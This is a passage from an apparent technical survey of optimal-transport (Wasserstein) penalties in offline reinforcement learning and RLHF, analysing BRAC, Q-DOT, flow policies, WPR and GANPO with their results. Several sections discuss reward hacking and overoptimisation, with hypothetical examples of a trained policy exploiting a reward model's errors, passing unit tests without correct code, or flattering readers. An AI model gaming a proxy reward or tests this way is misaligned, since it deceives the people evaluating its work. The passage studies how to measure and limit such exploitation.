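Zhang and colleagues replaced this KL bound with MMD on six datasets, with three seeds each. KL and MMD did about equally well on two Hopper datasets, and KL did slightly better on the medium-quality data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah. On the medium-expert datasets for those two robots, which combine logs from a medium policy and an expert, KL did far better, and MMD did no better than behavior cloning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to actions between the peaks of the two policies.

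Their table of final scores does not fit this explanation so neatly:

| Medium-expert dataset | Cloning | BEAR (MMD) | BRAC, policy regularisation / value penalty | BRAC+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 35.8 | 53.4 | 44.2 / 41.9 | 79.2 |
| Walker2d | 6.4 | 40.1 | 76.9 / 81.6 | 102.4 |
| Hopper | 111.9 | 96.3 | 1.9 / 0.8 | 111.2 |

BEAR, which penalises MMD, still beat behaviour cloning on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The BRAC baseline collapsed on Hopper, although Zhang and colleagues describe its penalty as a KL-family divergence estimated from samples. The estimation method may therefore matter as much as the choice of penalty. The comparison also does not show how often the medium and expert policies take different actions in the same state. If they mostly visit different states, there are few states with a gap between the two policies' actions.

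The pillar example suggests that a Wasserstein penalty with a single-peaked policy would run into the same problem, but BRAC+ does not test one.

The learning curves also show overoptimisation despite a penalty. On several datasets, the simulator return rose and then fell during training, and on three of them the average $Q$-value diverged. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, $Q$ can keep rising even while the policy stays within a small KL divergence of the behaviour policy. The policy moves slightly toward an action whose value the critic overestimates, the critic learns from its own estimate of that action, and the next update starts from a higher value.

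Their remedy penalises the critic's slope at the policy's actions, more strongly the further the policy moves from the logged data. This is meant to reduce $L$ in the Lipschitz guarantee, whereas the distance penalty reduces how far the policy moves. The slope penalty stabilised $Q$ and improved the return on most datasets. On one Hopper dataset, MMD training worked better without it, apparently because it also suppressed correct generalisation.

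### Q-DOT: learning the transport map

Omura and colleagues' method, Q-DOT, avoids a trained test function by using Brenier's theorem. If the behaviour policy has a density and the ground cost is squared Euclidean distance, the optimal way to transport the policy to another distribution is a map $T=\nabla\psi$, the gradient of a convex function $\psi$. The converse makes the method practical, because the gradient of any convex function is an optimal map from the behaviour policy to the action distribution it produces.

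In one dimension, the derivative of a convex function never decreases, so the map never reverses the order of two actions. Suppose the logged actions are 0 and 1, equally often, and the new ones are 0.6 and 1.2. Sending 0 to 0.6 and 1 to 1.2 gives an average squared displacement of 0.2. Swapping the destinations produces the same new distribution but raises the average to 0.8. A convex $\psi$ rules out the swap, so the average squared displacement equals $W_2^2$ at every stage of training.

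To keep $\psi$ convex, Omura and colleagues use an input-convex neural network. Each layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs with no negative weights, adds a linear function of the input, and applies a function that is convex and never decreases. The network takes the state and the action as inputs, and the map is its gradient with respect to the action alone. It trains to maximise

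$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{log}}\Big[Q\big(s,T(s,a)\big)-\beta\,\|a-T(s,a)\|^2\Big].$$

This penalty is an average over logged actions and requires no cloned policy. One logged action per state is enough for an unbiased estimate of the map's transport cost, which matters in continuous control because a log rarely contains more than one action for exactly the same state.

The critic comes from implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains values only on logged actions. It fits a state value $V(s)$ by weighting underestimates of $Q$ more heavily than overestimates (0.7 to 0.3 on most tasks), which pushes $V$ toward the value of the better logged actions. Overrated actions outside the log therefore never enter the critic's training targets, but the map still seeks high $Q$ values outside the log, so the policy can exploit the critic's errors there.

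The map can't serve as the final policy, because it needs a logged action as its input and a new state has none. Omura and colleagues therefore train a second policy $\pi$ to imitate the moved actions, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{log}}\Big[e^{\kappa\,(Q(s,T(s,a))-V(s))}\,\log\pi\big(T(s,a)\mid s\big)\Big].$$

This step, advantage-weighted regression, gives more weight to moved actions with a high estimated value. An action whose value is 0.1 above $V$ has a weight of 1.35 with $\kappa=3$ and 7.4 with $\kappa=20$. $Q$ therefore affects the policy that runs in the simulator through both the map and the weights, but the Wasserstein penalty applies only to the map.

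### What the Q-DOT results compare

The table gives total D4RL scores. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the critic's values for actions outside the logged data. The critic-based method is a baseline that Omura and colleagues built by combining IQL's value training with the dual $W_1$ penalty from BRAC.

| Domain | Cloning | CQL | IQL | Critic-based $W_1$ | Q-DOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 466.7 | 698.5 | 692.4 | 484.4 | 712.4 |
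| Antmaze (6 datasets) | 100.2 | 303.6 | 378.0 | 243.3 | 382.0 |
| Kitchen (3 datasets) | 154.5 | 144.6 | 159.8 | 50.4 | 178.3 |

(The paper prints a locomotion total of 480.1 for the critic-based method, but its nine scores add up to 484.4.)

The critic-based method did worst on logs that contain expert behaviour. On medium-expert data, it scored 22.6 for HalfCheetah and 17.6 for Hopper, while cloning scored 55.2 and 52.5. On a kitchen dataset of complete demonstrations, it scored 4.2, compared with 65.0 for cloning. It did about as well as Q-DOT on the medium-quality logs for HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Omura and colleagues found that its policy sometimes strayed far from the logged actions, so they also tried penalty weights up to 400, but it still failed on expert data.

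The trained test function is a more likely cause of the poor results than the Wasserstein distance itself. An undertrained test function underestimates the distance, and a larger penalty weight doesn't correct the estimate. Omura and colleagues point out that another study got similarly poor results from BRAC on D4RL when it used a trained test function for a different divergence. Wu and colleagues got a more favourable result with the same dual penalty, but they used data without an expert, where close imitation mattered less.

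The gap between Q-DOT and the critic-based method has other possible causes. Q-DOT uses $W_2^2$ and imitates moved actions by weighted regression, while the critic-based method uses $W_1$ and changes the policy directly along the gradient of $Q$ minus the penalty. For each domain, Omura and colleagues chose Q-DOT's settings from six values of $\beta$ and four of $\kappa$, but chose the critic-based method's penalty weight from only eight values.

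The comparison with IQL is closer to a controlled test of the map. As $\beta$ grows, the map approaches the identity and Q-DOT becomes IQL, which applies the same weighted regression to the logged actions themselves. Q-DOT leads IQL by a total of 20 points on locomotion, or about 2.2 per dataset, and 10.4 of those points come from medium-quality Hopper data. On medium-expert Hopper data, Q-DOT's standard error over six seeds was 13.0. It scored 25 points higher than IQL on one kitchen dataset and 8 points lower on another. Omura and colleagues took the IQL scores from the IQL paper and did not rerun the method.

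So moving actions away from the logged ones can help a little when the critic is reasonably good. The Q-DOT study is the most recent of these to compare Wasserstein penalties while holding the value training fixed. It does not show that Wasserstein is better than KL, because no version of Q-DOT replaces the transport penalty with a KL or MMD penalty. Only Wu and colleagues tested KL, MMD and Wasserstein within one framework.

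### When squared-error cloning is a Wasserstein penalty

TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu introduced in 2021, is far simpler. Its policy maximises $Q$ minus a multiple of the squared distance between its own action and the logged one. Omura and colleagues observe that for a deterministic policy this distance is exactly $W_2^2$. If all the probability ends up at a single action $\pi(s)$, there is only one possible coupling, and

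$$W_2^2=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}\|\pi(s)-a\|^2=\|\pi(s)-\bar a\|^2+\text{variance of the logged actions},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average logged action. The variance doesn't depend on the policy, so the penalty pulls the policy toward $\bar a$. At the pillar, $\bar a$ is straight ahead.

For a stochastic policy, the expected squared distance between a policy action and an independent logged action differs from $W_2^2$. If each action is left or right at random, the expected squared distance is about 2, even when the two distributions are identical and $W_2$ is zero. Penalizing this squared distance would push the policy to become deterministic.

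*Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) instead classifies TD3+BC as a KL method. Both classifications fit, because if the policy is a normal distribution with mean $\pi(s)$ and fixed variance $\sigma^2$, the negative log-probability of a logged action $a$ is $\|\pi(s)-a\|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Park and colleagues note that a KL penalty can depend on distances between actions when the policy is Gaussian. The loss is the same under either classification, so TD3+BC's good results (677.4 on the locomotion tasks) aren't evidence for Wasserstein over KL.

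### Flow policies and a bound on $W_2$

Park and colleagues apply squared error to policies that can have many peaks. They first clone the log with a flow policy, which draws a random input $z$ and moves it to an action in ten small steps along a learned velocity field. At the pillar, such a policy can send half the inputs left and the other half right. A second network $g$ then learns to go from $z$ to an action in a single step, by maximising

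$$\mathbb{E}_{s,z}\Big[Q\big(s,g(s,z)\big)-\beta\,\|g(s,z)-g_0(s,z)\|^2\Big],$$

where $g_0$ is the cloned flow policy. As in the proximal gradient method of the previous section, pairing the actions that come from the same $z$ makes the average squared distance an upper bound on $W_2^2$. Here the bound is on the distance from a clone of the log, not from the previous policy.

The bound can be loose. If $g$ sent every input to the opposite side of the pillar, the two action distributions would be the same and $W_2$ would be zero, but the penalty would be about 4. This looseness only makes the penalty more cautious, since a small penalty still guarantees a small $W_2$ from the clone. If the clone is imperfect, its own distance from the log must be added to the bound.

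Park and colleagues compared their method, FQL, with nine others on 73 tasks. The table shows average scores over the 50 OGBench tasks that give the agent direct state information. The first four methods build on flow policies and share code and architecture, and Park and colleagues tuned each one separately.

| Method | How it uses $Q$ | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| FQL | Trains the one-step policy with the $W_2$ bound | 44 |
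| IFQL | Draws several cloned actions and keeps the best | 30 |
| FBRAC | Trains the flow itself through all its steps | 29 |
| FAWAC | Clones the log with advantage weights | 16 |
| ReBRAC | Trains a Gaussian policy with a cloning penalty | 31 |

FAWAC is the closest to a KL method among the flow policies, but it differs from FQL in both its penalty and how it trains the policy. Park and colleagues attribute FQL's lead to the way it trains the policy, not to the Wasserstein connection. IFQL, which stays within the clone's support because it only chooses among cloned actions, beat FQL 25 to 17 on the harder puzzle tasks, and ReBRAC beat FQL 59 to 52 on D4RL's twelve hand-manipulation tasks. The penalty weight again needed separate tuning for each environment.

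*Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026) proves a related bound for a loss that compares a one-step policy with the velocity field of the cloned flow. $W_2^2$ is at most $e^{2L}$ times this loss, where $L$ is the field's Lipschitz constant. The factor is 7.4 for $L=1$ and about 400 for $L=3$, so a small loss guarantees a small distance only if $L$ is small.

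### A transport budget in place of a penalty

*Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drops the penalty. It draws five actions from a cloned policy and moves them a fixed number of steps toward higher $Q$. Each action follows a kernel-weighted average of the slopes of $Q$ at all five. The agent then takes the action with the highest $Q$. The number and size of the steps form a transport budget that limits how far the policy can move from the clone.

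They prove that after $n$ steps of size $\eta$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\le\frac{2\eta n}{h\sqrt e}\Big(\frac{L_Q}{\tau}+\frac{1}{h\sqrt e}\Big),$$

where $L_Q$ is the Lipschitz constant of $Q$, $h$ the kernel's width and $\tau$ the weight of an entropy bonus. For $n=5$, $\eta=\tau=0.1$ and $L_Q=h=1$, the bound is 6.4. Squared MMD can't exceed 2 with this kernel, so the bound is uninformative there.

The version they run in practice has no entropy bonus, and a direct argument gives a more useful limit on how far its actions can move. Each kernel weight is at most 1 and each slope is at most $L_Q$, so no action moves further than $\eta nL_Q$ before the agent picks one of the five. With the numbers above, that limit is 0.5. It grows with the critic's slope, so an action can move further on a sharp false peak in $Q$ than on a gentle one.

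Xu and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy can give substantial probability to actions that were rare under the reference, which they present as an advantage over methods that only reweight reference actions. In a toy problem with a learned reward model and logged actions from low-reward regions, their method reached a higher true reward than FQL or the best of 20 cloned actions. In that problem, following the learned model outside the data still led toward higher true reward. For critics with large errors outside the data, they suggest setting the number of steps to zero at test time, so that the method only chooses among cloned actions. A developer without access to the true return would have to guess whether the critic is reliable enough outside the data to use more steps.

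## Language-model training with a Wasserstein penalty

In 2020, researchers added an optimal-transport term to the training of systems for machine translation, summarisation and image captioning. The term was meant to preserve meaning and, when combined with reinforcement learning, to narrow the range of outputs that training explored. Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), which Na and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, replaces the usual KL penalty in RLHF with a transport distance and leaves the rest of the training procedure unchanged.

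### From token distances to a penalty

WPR works on next-token distributions, one position at a time:

1. Before training, the program measures the Euclidean distance $d_{ij}$ between the reference model's embeddings of nearby tokens and stores $K_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}/\varepsilon}$, with $\varepsilon=0.01$.
2. The current policy writes an answer, and the reward model scores it at the end.
3. At each position, the program takes both models' next-token distributions and runs the Sinkhorn algorithm, for up to 10 iterations on summaries and 50 on dialogue. This gives every token a dual value, which acts as its price.
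4. The program subtracts $\beta$ times the price of the token that the policy actually chose from the reward at that position.
5. PPO updates the policy with these penalised rewards.

In the last step, a value network predicts how much penalised reward is still to come at each point in the answer. PPO raises the probability of tokens that turn out better than predicted and lowers the probability of those that turn out worse. It also clips each update, so changing a sampled token's probability by more than 20% in a single update brings no further benefit.

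A KL penalty fits into the same procedure, with the log ratio as the price, but that price ignores the chosen token's neighbours.

### Why the price gives the right gradient

The smoothed distance at one position is the solution of the dual problem

$$D(\pi)=\max_{f,g}\Big\{\sum_i f_i\,\pi_0(i)+\sum_j g_j\,\pi(j)-\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}e^{(f_i+g_j-d_{ij})/\varepsilon}\Big\},$$

where $f_i$ is the price of reference token $i$ and $g_j$ the price of the trained policy's token $j$. The best prices change whenever the policy changes, so one might expect the gradient of $D$ to include the derivatives of the prices. By the envelope theorem, it doesn't. At a maximum, a small change in the prices leaves the value the same to first order, so only the direct dependence on $\pi(j)$ remains:

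$$\nabla_\theta D=\sum_j g_j\,\nabla_\theta\pi(j)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[g_y\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big].$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient for a fixed penalty of $g_y$ on token $y$, so PPO can treat $g_y$ as a constant. Adding the same number to every $g_y$ leaves the gradient unchanged, because the probabilities sum to 1.

In the two-token example used earlier for the Sinkhorn algorithm, the reference policy is (0.5, 0.5), the trained policy is (0.8, 0.2), and the first token's dual potential is 1.19 higher than the second's. Raising the first token's probability to 0.81 raises the smoothed distance by about 0.012, which is 0.01 times that difference. At a policy of (0.6, 0.4), the difference is only 0.48, so the program has to recompute the potentials as the policy changes.

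Na and colleagues derive the penalty differently, by treating everything in the dual objective except the average potential $\sum_j g_j\pi(j)$ as constant with respect to the policy. This is not exact, because the reference potentials $f_i$ also change with the policy, but by the envelope theorem it does not affect the gradient at a single position.

The token penalties in each context should average to the transport distance, but their mean differs from it by an amount that varies with the context. This matters for earlier tokens, because they influence which contexts come later and PPO includes the later penalties in their returns. In the two-token example, with the starting values in the paper's algorithm, the mean penalty is 0.12 higher at (0.8, 0.2) than where the policies match, while the distance is 0.19 higher. An early token that leads to such a context therefore receives only about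 60% of the penalty it should. Adding $\sum_i f_i\pi_0(i)$ to every token's penalty in a context would fix this with almost no extra computation. KL needs no such correction, because the average log ratio equals the divergence.

The envelope argument also assumes that the Sinkhorn algorithm has converged, which after ten iterations is not certain.

### The sign of the penalty

The optimal plan moves $e^{(f_i+g_j-d_{ij})/\varepsilon}$ from $i$ to $j$. In the Sinkhorn form of the plan, this equals a factor for $i$, times $K_{ij}$, times a factor for $j$. The factor for the trained policy's token is therefore $e^{g_j/\varepsilon}$, and the price is

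$$g_j=+\varepsilon\log(\text{factor for } j).$$

Na and colleagues define the factor in exactly this way in their appendix, but a few lines later they write the price with a minus sign. This causes the sign error noted earlier, which the pseudocode repeats.

The penalty's correlation with KL is only indirect evidence that the experiments used the correct sign. The source code that computes the prices would show whether they did.

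### Truncation brings back a hard limit

WPR shortens the calculation in two ways. First, it treats distances beyond each token's 512 nearest neighbours as infinite, which sets those entries of $K$ to zero, and it mirrors the remaining entries to keep $K$ symmetric. Second, at each position it keeps only the 128 most probable tokens under each model, plus the token the policy chose, and assigns all remaining probability to a single dummy token. This leaves at most 258 entries per model, so each iteration handles about 67,000 pairs.

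The infinite distances restore a kind of support constraint. Probability can now reach a token only from the token itself or one of its neighbours, so the distance stays finite only if

$$\pi(y)\le\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{neighbours of }y}\pi_0(i)$$

for every token $y$, counting $y$ among its own neighbours. (The same condition has to hold for every group of tokens.) In the three-token example, suppose "table" is not a neighbour of "cat" or "kitten". The reference gives "table" a probability of 0.05, so the policy can't raise it above 0.05 without making the distance infinite. But "kitten" may rise from 0.05 to 0.95.

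This limit does not depend on how rare the token was under the reference model. If "kitten" had a reference probability of one in a billion, it could still receive all of the probability of "cat". WPR therefore blocks exploits whose tokens are unlike any the reference model would be likely to produce at that point, but not those that replace a common word with a rare neighbour. "May" and "will" are probably neighbours, so replacing "may" with "will" to make a false promise would stay within the limit.

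The dummy token, however, merges the unlisted tokens of both models, so differences among them are lost. It also offers a way around the limit if its distance from real tokens is finite, but the written description of the method doesn't specify that distance.

In practice, an infinite distance doesn't produce an infinite penalty, because the program stops after a set number of iterations. For a token with no neighbours that carry any probability, the Sinkhorn steps can be worked out by hand. After $n$ iterations, its price is

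$$g_y=\varepsilon\Big[(n-1)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\log\pi(y)\Big].$$

Apart from the last term, this is the KL penalty with a weight of $\varepsilon(n-1)$. If the probability of "table" goes from 0.05 to 0.90, the penalty is 0.26 after 10 iterations, 0.84 after 30 and 1.41 after 50. It keeps growing with more iterations, so for isolated tokens the number of iterations works like a second penalty coefficient.

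Besides their penalties, both the KL and the WPR runs limited rare tokens by sampling only from the policy's 50 most probable tokens at each position during training. An exploit that starts with a rarer token never appears in the sampled answers, so training can't reinforce it directly. The experiments are therefore a mild test of what happens without KL's support constraint.

### Design and results

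The main experiments used Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on two tasks. In the TL;DR task, the model summarises Reddit posts, and in the HH-RLHF task it continues a conversation as a helpful and harmless assistant. Na and colleagues split each dataset into 20% for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for PPO. They used the same fine-tuned model and reward model for all the penalties, tried eight values of $\beta$ between 0.0001 and 0.5 for each penalty, and reported the best model.

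Each of the five evaluation runs used 50 prompts drawn from the validation data. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o was shown the answers in random order and asked which was better. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won against the fine-tuned reference model and against the KL-trained model.

| Penalty | TL;DR: vs reference | TL;DR: vs KL | HH-RLHF: vs reference | HH-RLHF: vs KL |
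|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.848 | – | 0.828 | – |
| Forward KL | 0.316 | 0.040 | 0.808 | 0.564 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.540 | 0.204 | 0.744 | 0.424 |
| Alpha divergence | 0.724 | 0.304 | 0.792 | 0.524 |
| Total variation | 0.364 | 0.052 | 0.748 | 0.376 |
| Chi-squared | 0.904 | 0.540 | 0.796 | 0.344 |
| WPR | 0.924 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.616 |

("KL" is the usual penalty, often called reverse KL. Forward KL averages the log ratio over the reference's tokens instead of the trained policy's.)

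With 250 comparisons, a win rate near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.03, which matches the margins that Na and colleagues report. WPR's win rates of 0.608 and 0.616 therefore exceed 0.5 by much more than the evaluation noise. However, the margins come from repeating the evaluation, not the training, so they don't include variation between training runs.

WPR's lead over KL is smaller elsewhere. WPR beat KL in 53.2% of comparisons with Gemma-7B on TL;DR, only one standard error above 50%, and in 56.0% with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat on dialogue, about two standard errors above 50%. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational questions graded by GPT-4, WPR scored 4.272 and KL 4.000, but every other penalty also beat KL, and the alpha divergence scored 4.256, within 0.02 of WPR.

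The comparison with total variation should have been the most informative, because $W_1$ becomes total variation if all tokens are equally far apart. If $W_1$ did much better, that would suggest that the token distances matter. However, there is a problem with how the paper turns these divergences into penalties. Each has the form $\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,F(u_y)$, where $u_y=\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ and $F$ is a convex function. The correct penalty for token $y$ is the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$, which is $F'(u_y)$, but the paper subtracts $F(u_y)/u_y$ from the reward. For KL, the two expressions differ only by a constant, but for the other divergences they can push a token's probability in opposite directions.

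With total variation, where $F(u)=\tfrac12|u-1|$, a token that is half as likely under the trained model as under the reference should receive a penalty of $-0.5$, a bonus that raises its probability. The printed penalty is $+0.5$, which lowers it further. If the training program used the penalties in this form as fixed rewards, only KL among these baselines had a correct gradient. Na and colleagues attribute the poor results to exploding probability ratios, which may also have contributed. Either way, WPR against KL is the only comparison in the table that provides much evidence, and because the two differ in the whole penalty, it can't isolate the effect of the token distances.

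A separate experiment trained CodeGemma-7B to solve programming problems from the APPS collection. The reward came from running the code: $-1$ if it failed to compile, $-0.6$ for a runtime error, and otherwise between $-0.3$ and 1, depending on the share of unit tests passed. On 5,000 test problems, the share solved at the first attempt was 7.84% for the reference model, 8.32% with KL and 8.79% with WPR. WPR solved about 24 more problems than KL and led at all three difficulty levels, by 0.78, 0.47 and 0.16 percentage points. Unit tests were used for both the training reward and the evaluation, so a problem counts as solved even if the program passes its tests without being correct.

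WPR adds little training time. A thousand steps took 4.593 hours, 2.5% longer than the 4.481 hours with KL. Memory is a bigger obstacle. Peak use on one GPU rose from 64.05 to 78.98 GB, mostly because the stored token table takes up about 12.8 GB. The table's size doesn't depend on the size of the model, so it takes up a smaller share of the memory used by larger models with the same vocabulary.

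### What the ablations suggest

Na and colleagues also changed one setting of WPR at a time on TL;DR and compared each result with the same KL-trained model.

| Setting | Win rate over KL |
|---|---|
| Default: Euclidean distance, 512 neighbours, 128 tokens, $\varepsilon=0.01$, 10 iterations | 0.608 |
| Cosine distance | 0.644 |
| Distances from Gemma-7B's embeddings | 0.556 |
| 256 neighbours | 0.572 |
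| 64 tokens | 0.528 |
| 256 tokens | 0.584 |
| $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.552 |
| $\varepsilon=0.02$ | 0.564 |
| $\varepsilon=0.005$ | 0.612 |
| 5 iterations | 0.328 |
| 30 iterations | 0.536 |

The difference between two of these win rates has a standard error of about 0.04 or slightly more, so most of the rows are hard to tell apart. The cosine result is less than one standard error above the default, and using the larger model's embeddings lowered the score by just over one standard error. Na and colleagues suggest that a policy fits best with its own model's geometry, and Gemma-7B also did slightly better with its own embeddings (0.712 against the 2B KL model) than with Gemma-2B's (0.684). Still, embeddings from a larger model, which presumably represents meaning better, did not visibly help, though one might have hoped they would if WPR worked by recognising which tokens are similar in meaning.

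The number of Sinkhorn iterations had by far the largest effect. With five iterations, WPR lost to KL about two times out of three. Its win rate was 0.608 with ten and 0.536 with thirty. The result with five fits the idea that a poorly converged distance is a poor penalty. But thirty iterations approximate the true Sinkhorn distance more closely than ten, so if the gain came from accuracy, the win rate should have risen or stayed the same from ten to thirty.

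Noise could explain this, since the gap is only about 1.8 standard errors even without counting variation between training runs. The penalty may also have been too heavy, because it grows with more iterations, as the formula for isolated tokens shows, while $\beta$ stayed at the value chosen for ten iterations. In the dialogue experiment, WPR ran up to fifty iterations with a $\beta$ one hundredth as large (0.0005 instead of 0.05) and still beat KL. A fair test of convergence would retune $\beta$ for each number of iterations.

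A more serious doubt is that WPR may have acted almost like a KL penalty in these experiments, because the token distances are so large relative to $\varepsilon$. The average distance between a model's ten most likely next tokens was between 3.6 and 3.8. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the corresponding entry of $K$ is about $e^{-360}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The paper does not mention rescaling the distances. Without rescaling, nearly every token is isolated, and the formula given above applies throughout. The equivalent KL coefficient is then about $\beta\varepsilon(n-1)$. On TL;DR, this is $0.05\times0.01\times9=0.0045$, almost the same as the best coefficient found for KL itself, 0.005.

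Several results are evidence against this. Under the same formula, five iterations at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and ten at $\varepsilon=0.005$ should give nearly equal penalties, with coefficients of 0.002 and 0.00225, yet the win rates were 0.328 and 0.612. On dialogue, the formula gives a coefficient of about 0.00025, a quarter of the best KL coefficient. Na and colleagues report that the algorithm converged stably on the dialogue data, which it would not do for isolated tokens. In an answer about the largest fair in Massachusetts, the word "fairs" received a large KL penalty but a small transport penalty, because the reference model gave a similar word a higher probability. The distances therefore probably had some influence, but it is impossible to say how much without knowing their scale, which matters as much as $\beta$.

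### How different the penalty is from KL

During training on TL;DR, the KL and transport penalties had a correlation of 0.917, so a straight-line fit on the KL penalty accounts for 84% of the variation in the transport penalty. Some of this correlation could arise because both penalties grow as the policy moves away from the reference. After Na and colleagues multiplied each penalty by its best $\beta$ and put both on a common scale, the fitted line had a slope of 0.579. WPR therefore usually penalized the policy less than KL did, and part of its gain might come from this weaker restriction.

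Part of the evidence for a semantic effect is the BERTScore correlations given earlier, which account for less than 5% of the variation. Na and colleagues also found that the ten most likely next tokens were closer together in embedding distance after training with WPR (3.59 on average) than with KL (3.78), which they call semantic coherence. But WPR uses the same kind of distance to penalise moves to distant tokens, so it is likely to bring these tokens somewhat closer together whether or not the answers make more sense.

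On dialogue, WPR did better than the reference model over a broad range of $\beta$, while the other divergences trained stably only within narrow ranges. This would help a developer who can do only a few training runs, though WPR still needs a suitable $\beta$.

### Win rates and proxy exploitation

Because GPT-4o wasn't used to train these policies, its judgements are more informative than the reward model's scores. But each win rate compares two finished models, so it can't show whether either was overoptimised during training.

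Suppose the KL-trained model ends with a true reward of 1.2 and the WPR model with 1.3. Both rewards may have risen steadily, with the WPR model learning faster. The KL-trained model may instead have reached 1.5 and then fallen back as it exploited the reward model, while WPR prevented this. Or the WPR model might have reached 1.8 and lost more to exploitation than the KL-trained model did. All three histories would give WPR the same win rate. Distinguishing them would require the proxy reward and an independent measure of quality at many points in both runs.

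Another limitation is that the judge's prompt for dialogue covered only which answer was more helpful, although the data also concern harmlessness. A policy that had learned to give dangerous advice in a helpful tone could have won such comparisons.

One of the paper's sample summaries, from the WPR model, reverses a detail of the original post. In the post, a man blocks a reckless driver from following him into an apartment complex, and the gate comes down between them. In the summary, the gate "raised up blocking him out". GPT-4o still preferred this summary to the KL model's, reasonably enough, because the KL model's summary invented a collision. A single example doesn't show how often either method makes mistakes. But embedding distances tend to penalise replacing a word with its opposite too little, and an overall preference between two flawed summaries doesn't count such errors.

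The missing measurement would not be hard to make. Na and colleagues released a script that stores a model's answers with their reward-model scores, and another that uses GPT-4 to compare answers. Anyone who repeats the training could run both on a series of checkpoints.

### GANPO: a penalty on hidden states

*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same weakness of KL. "Hi there" and "Good morning to you" share no words but mean much the same, while "Hit there" differs from "Hi there" by one letter but means something different. The paper's method, GANPO, is not an optimal-transport method, but it compares the models' internal representations of text instead of their token probabilities.

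GANPO is an add-on for methods that learn directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. One of these methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both changes against the reference model. Another, SimPO, uses no reference model.

GANPO runs the same answer through the policy being trained and the reference model, and takes the hidden states from the last layer of each. A discriminator network learns to tell which model the hidden states came from. GANPO trains the policy both to fit the preferences and to make its hidden states harder to distinguish from the reference's. It uses one discriminator for preferred answers and another for rejected answers, and each also learns to separate good answers from bad ones.

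With an ideal discriminator, this amounts to penalising a divergence that is zero only if the two distributions of hidden states match. The divergence uses no ground metric, and the discriminator can be arbitrarily steep, unlike the test function in the dual form of $W_1$, so the Lipschitz guarantee doesn't apply. GANPO also compares two models' representations of answers from a fixed dataset, whereas WPR compares their next-token predictions on the policy's own answers.

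Jiang and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares answers to open-ended instructions. The figures are win rates in per cent, corrected for answer length.

| Model | DPO | DPO with GANPO | SimPO | SimPO with GANPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 27.79 | 29.69 | 36.03 | 36.74 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.34 | 33.87 | 48.31 | 50.48 |

The gains are between 0.7 and 2.2 points, with answers of almost the same length, and depend on the kind of discriminator. For Gemma2-2B with DPO, a transformer that reads the whole sequence produced the gain shown in the table. A small feed-forward network scored 27.52 and a fixed squared-error comparison scored 27.03, both slightly below plain DPO. The squared-error version is the closest to a transport penalty. If it compares the two models' hidden states for the same text, its average is an upper bound on $W_2^2$ between the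 two distributions, like the bound Park and colleagues used for actions. Measuring distance in a richer space was therefore not enough by itself to improve on plain DPO.

An experiment by Jiang and colleagues comes close to testing proxy exploitation. They trained a Gemma2-2B reward model as a proxy and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. They then used both the proxy and the discriminator to score answers sampled at high temperatures, which make the text more random. The proxy's scores had a correlation with the gold scores of only 0.14 at a temperature of 1.5 and $-0.50$ at 2.0, while the discriminator's correlations were 0.59 and 0.52.

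They describe the proxy's failure as reward hacking, but the unusual text came from random sampling, not from a policy trained to score highly on the proxy. Many answers sampled at these temperatures are probably incoherent, and a network that has learned what the reference's hidden states look like may just be good at detecting incoherence. It could miss a fluent answer that flatters the reader or confidently states a falsehood. The experiment does suggest that a measure of distance from the reference can stay informative when a reward model no longer is.

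## Experiments that score both the proxy and the true reward

Tracking the proxy reward and an independent measure of true quality throughout a run is a direct test of overoptimisation. As with trust regions, a fair way to compare two penalties is to compare their true rewards at the same proxy reward. A few experiments with a transport penalty measure both rewards, but none compares penalties this way.

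### A stronger reward model in place of people

The design comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which appeared at a conference in 2023. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so a large "gold" reward model takes the place of the human judges:

1. A policy writes pairs of answers, and the gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labels the better answer in each pair. This gives 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of them held out for testing.
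2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from these labels and become the proxies.
3. The policy optimises a proxy, either through PPO or through best-of-$n$ sampling.
4. The gold model scores the resulting answers, but these scores play no part in the optimisation.

Gao and colleagues plotted both scores against the KL divergence from the initial policy. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, the gold score followed

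$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the true reward declined more slowly. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. The formula for the best-of-$n$ curve was chosen using data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and then tested up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

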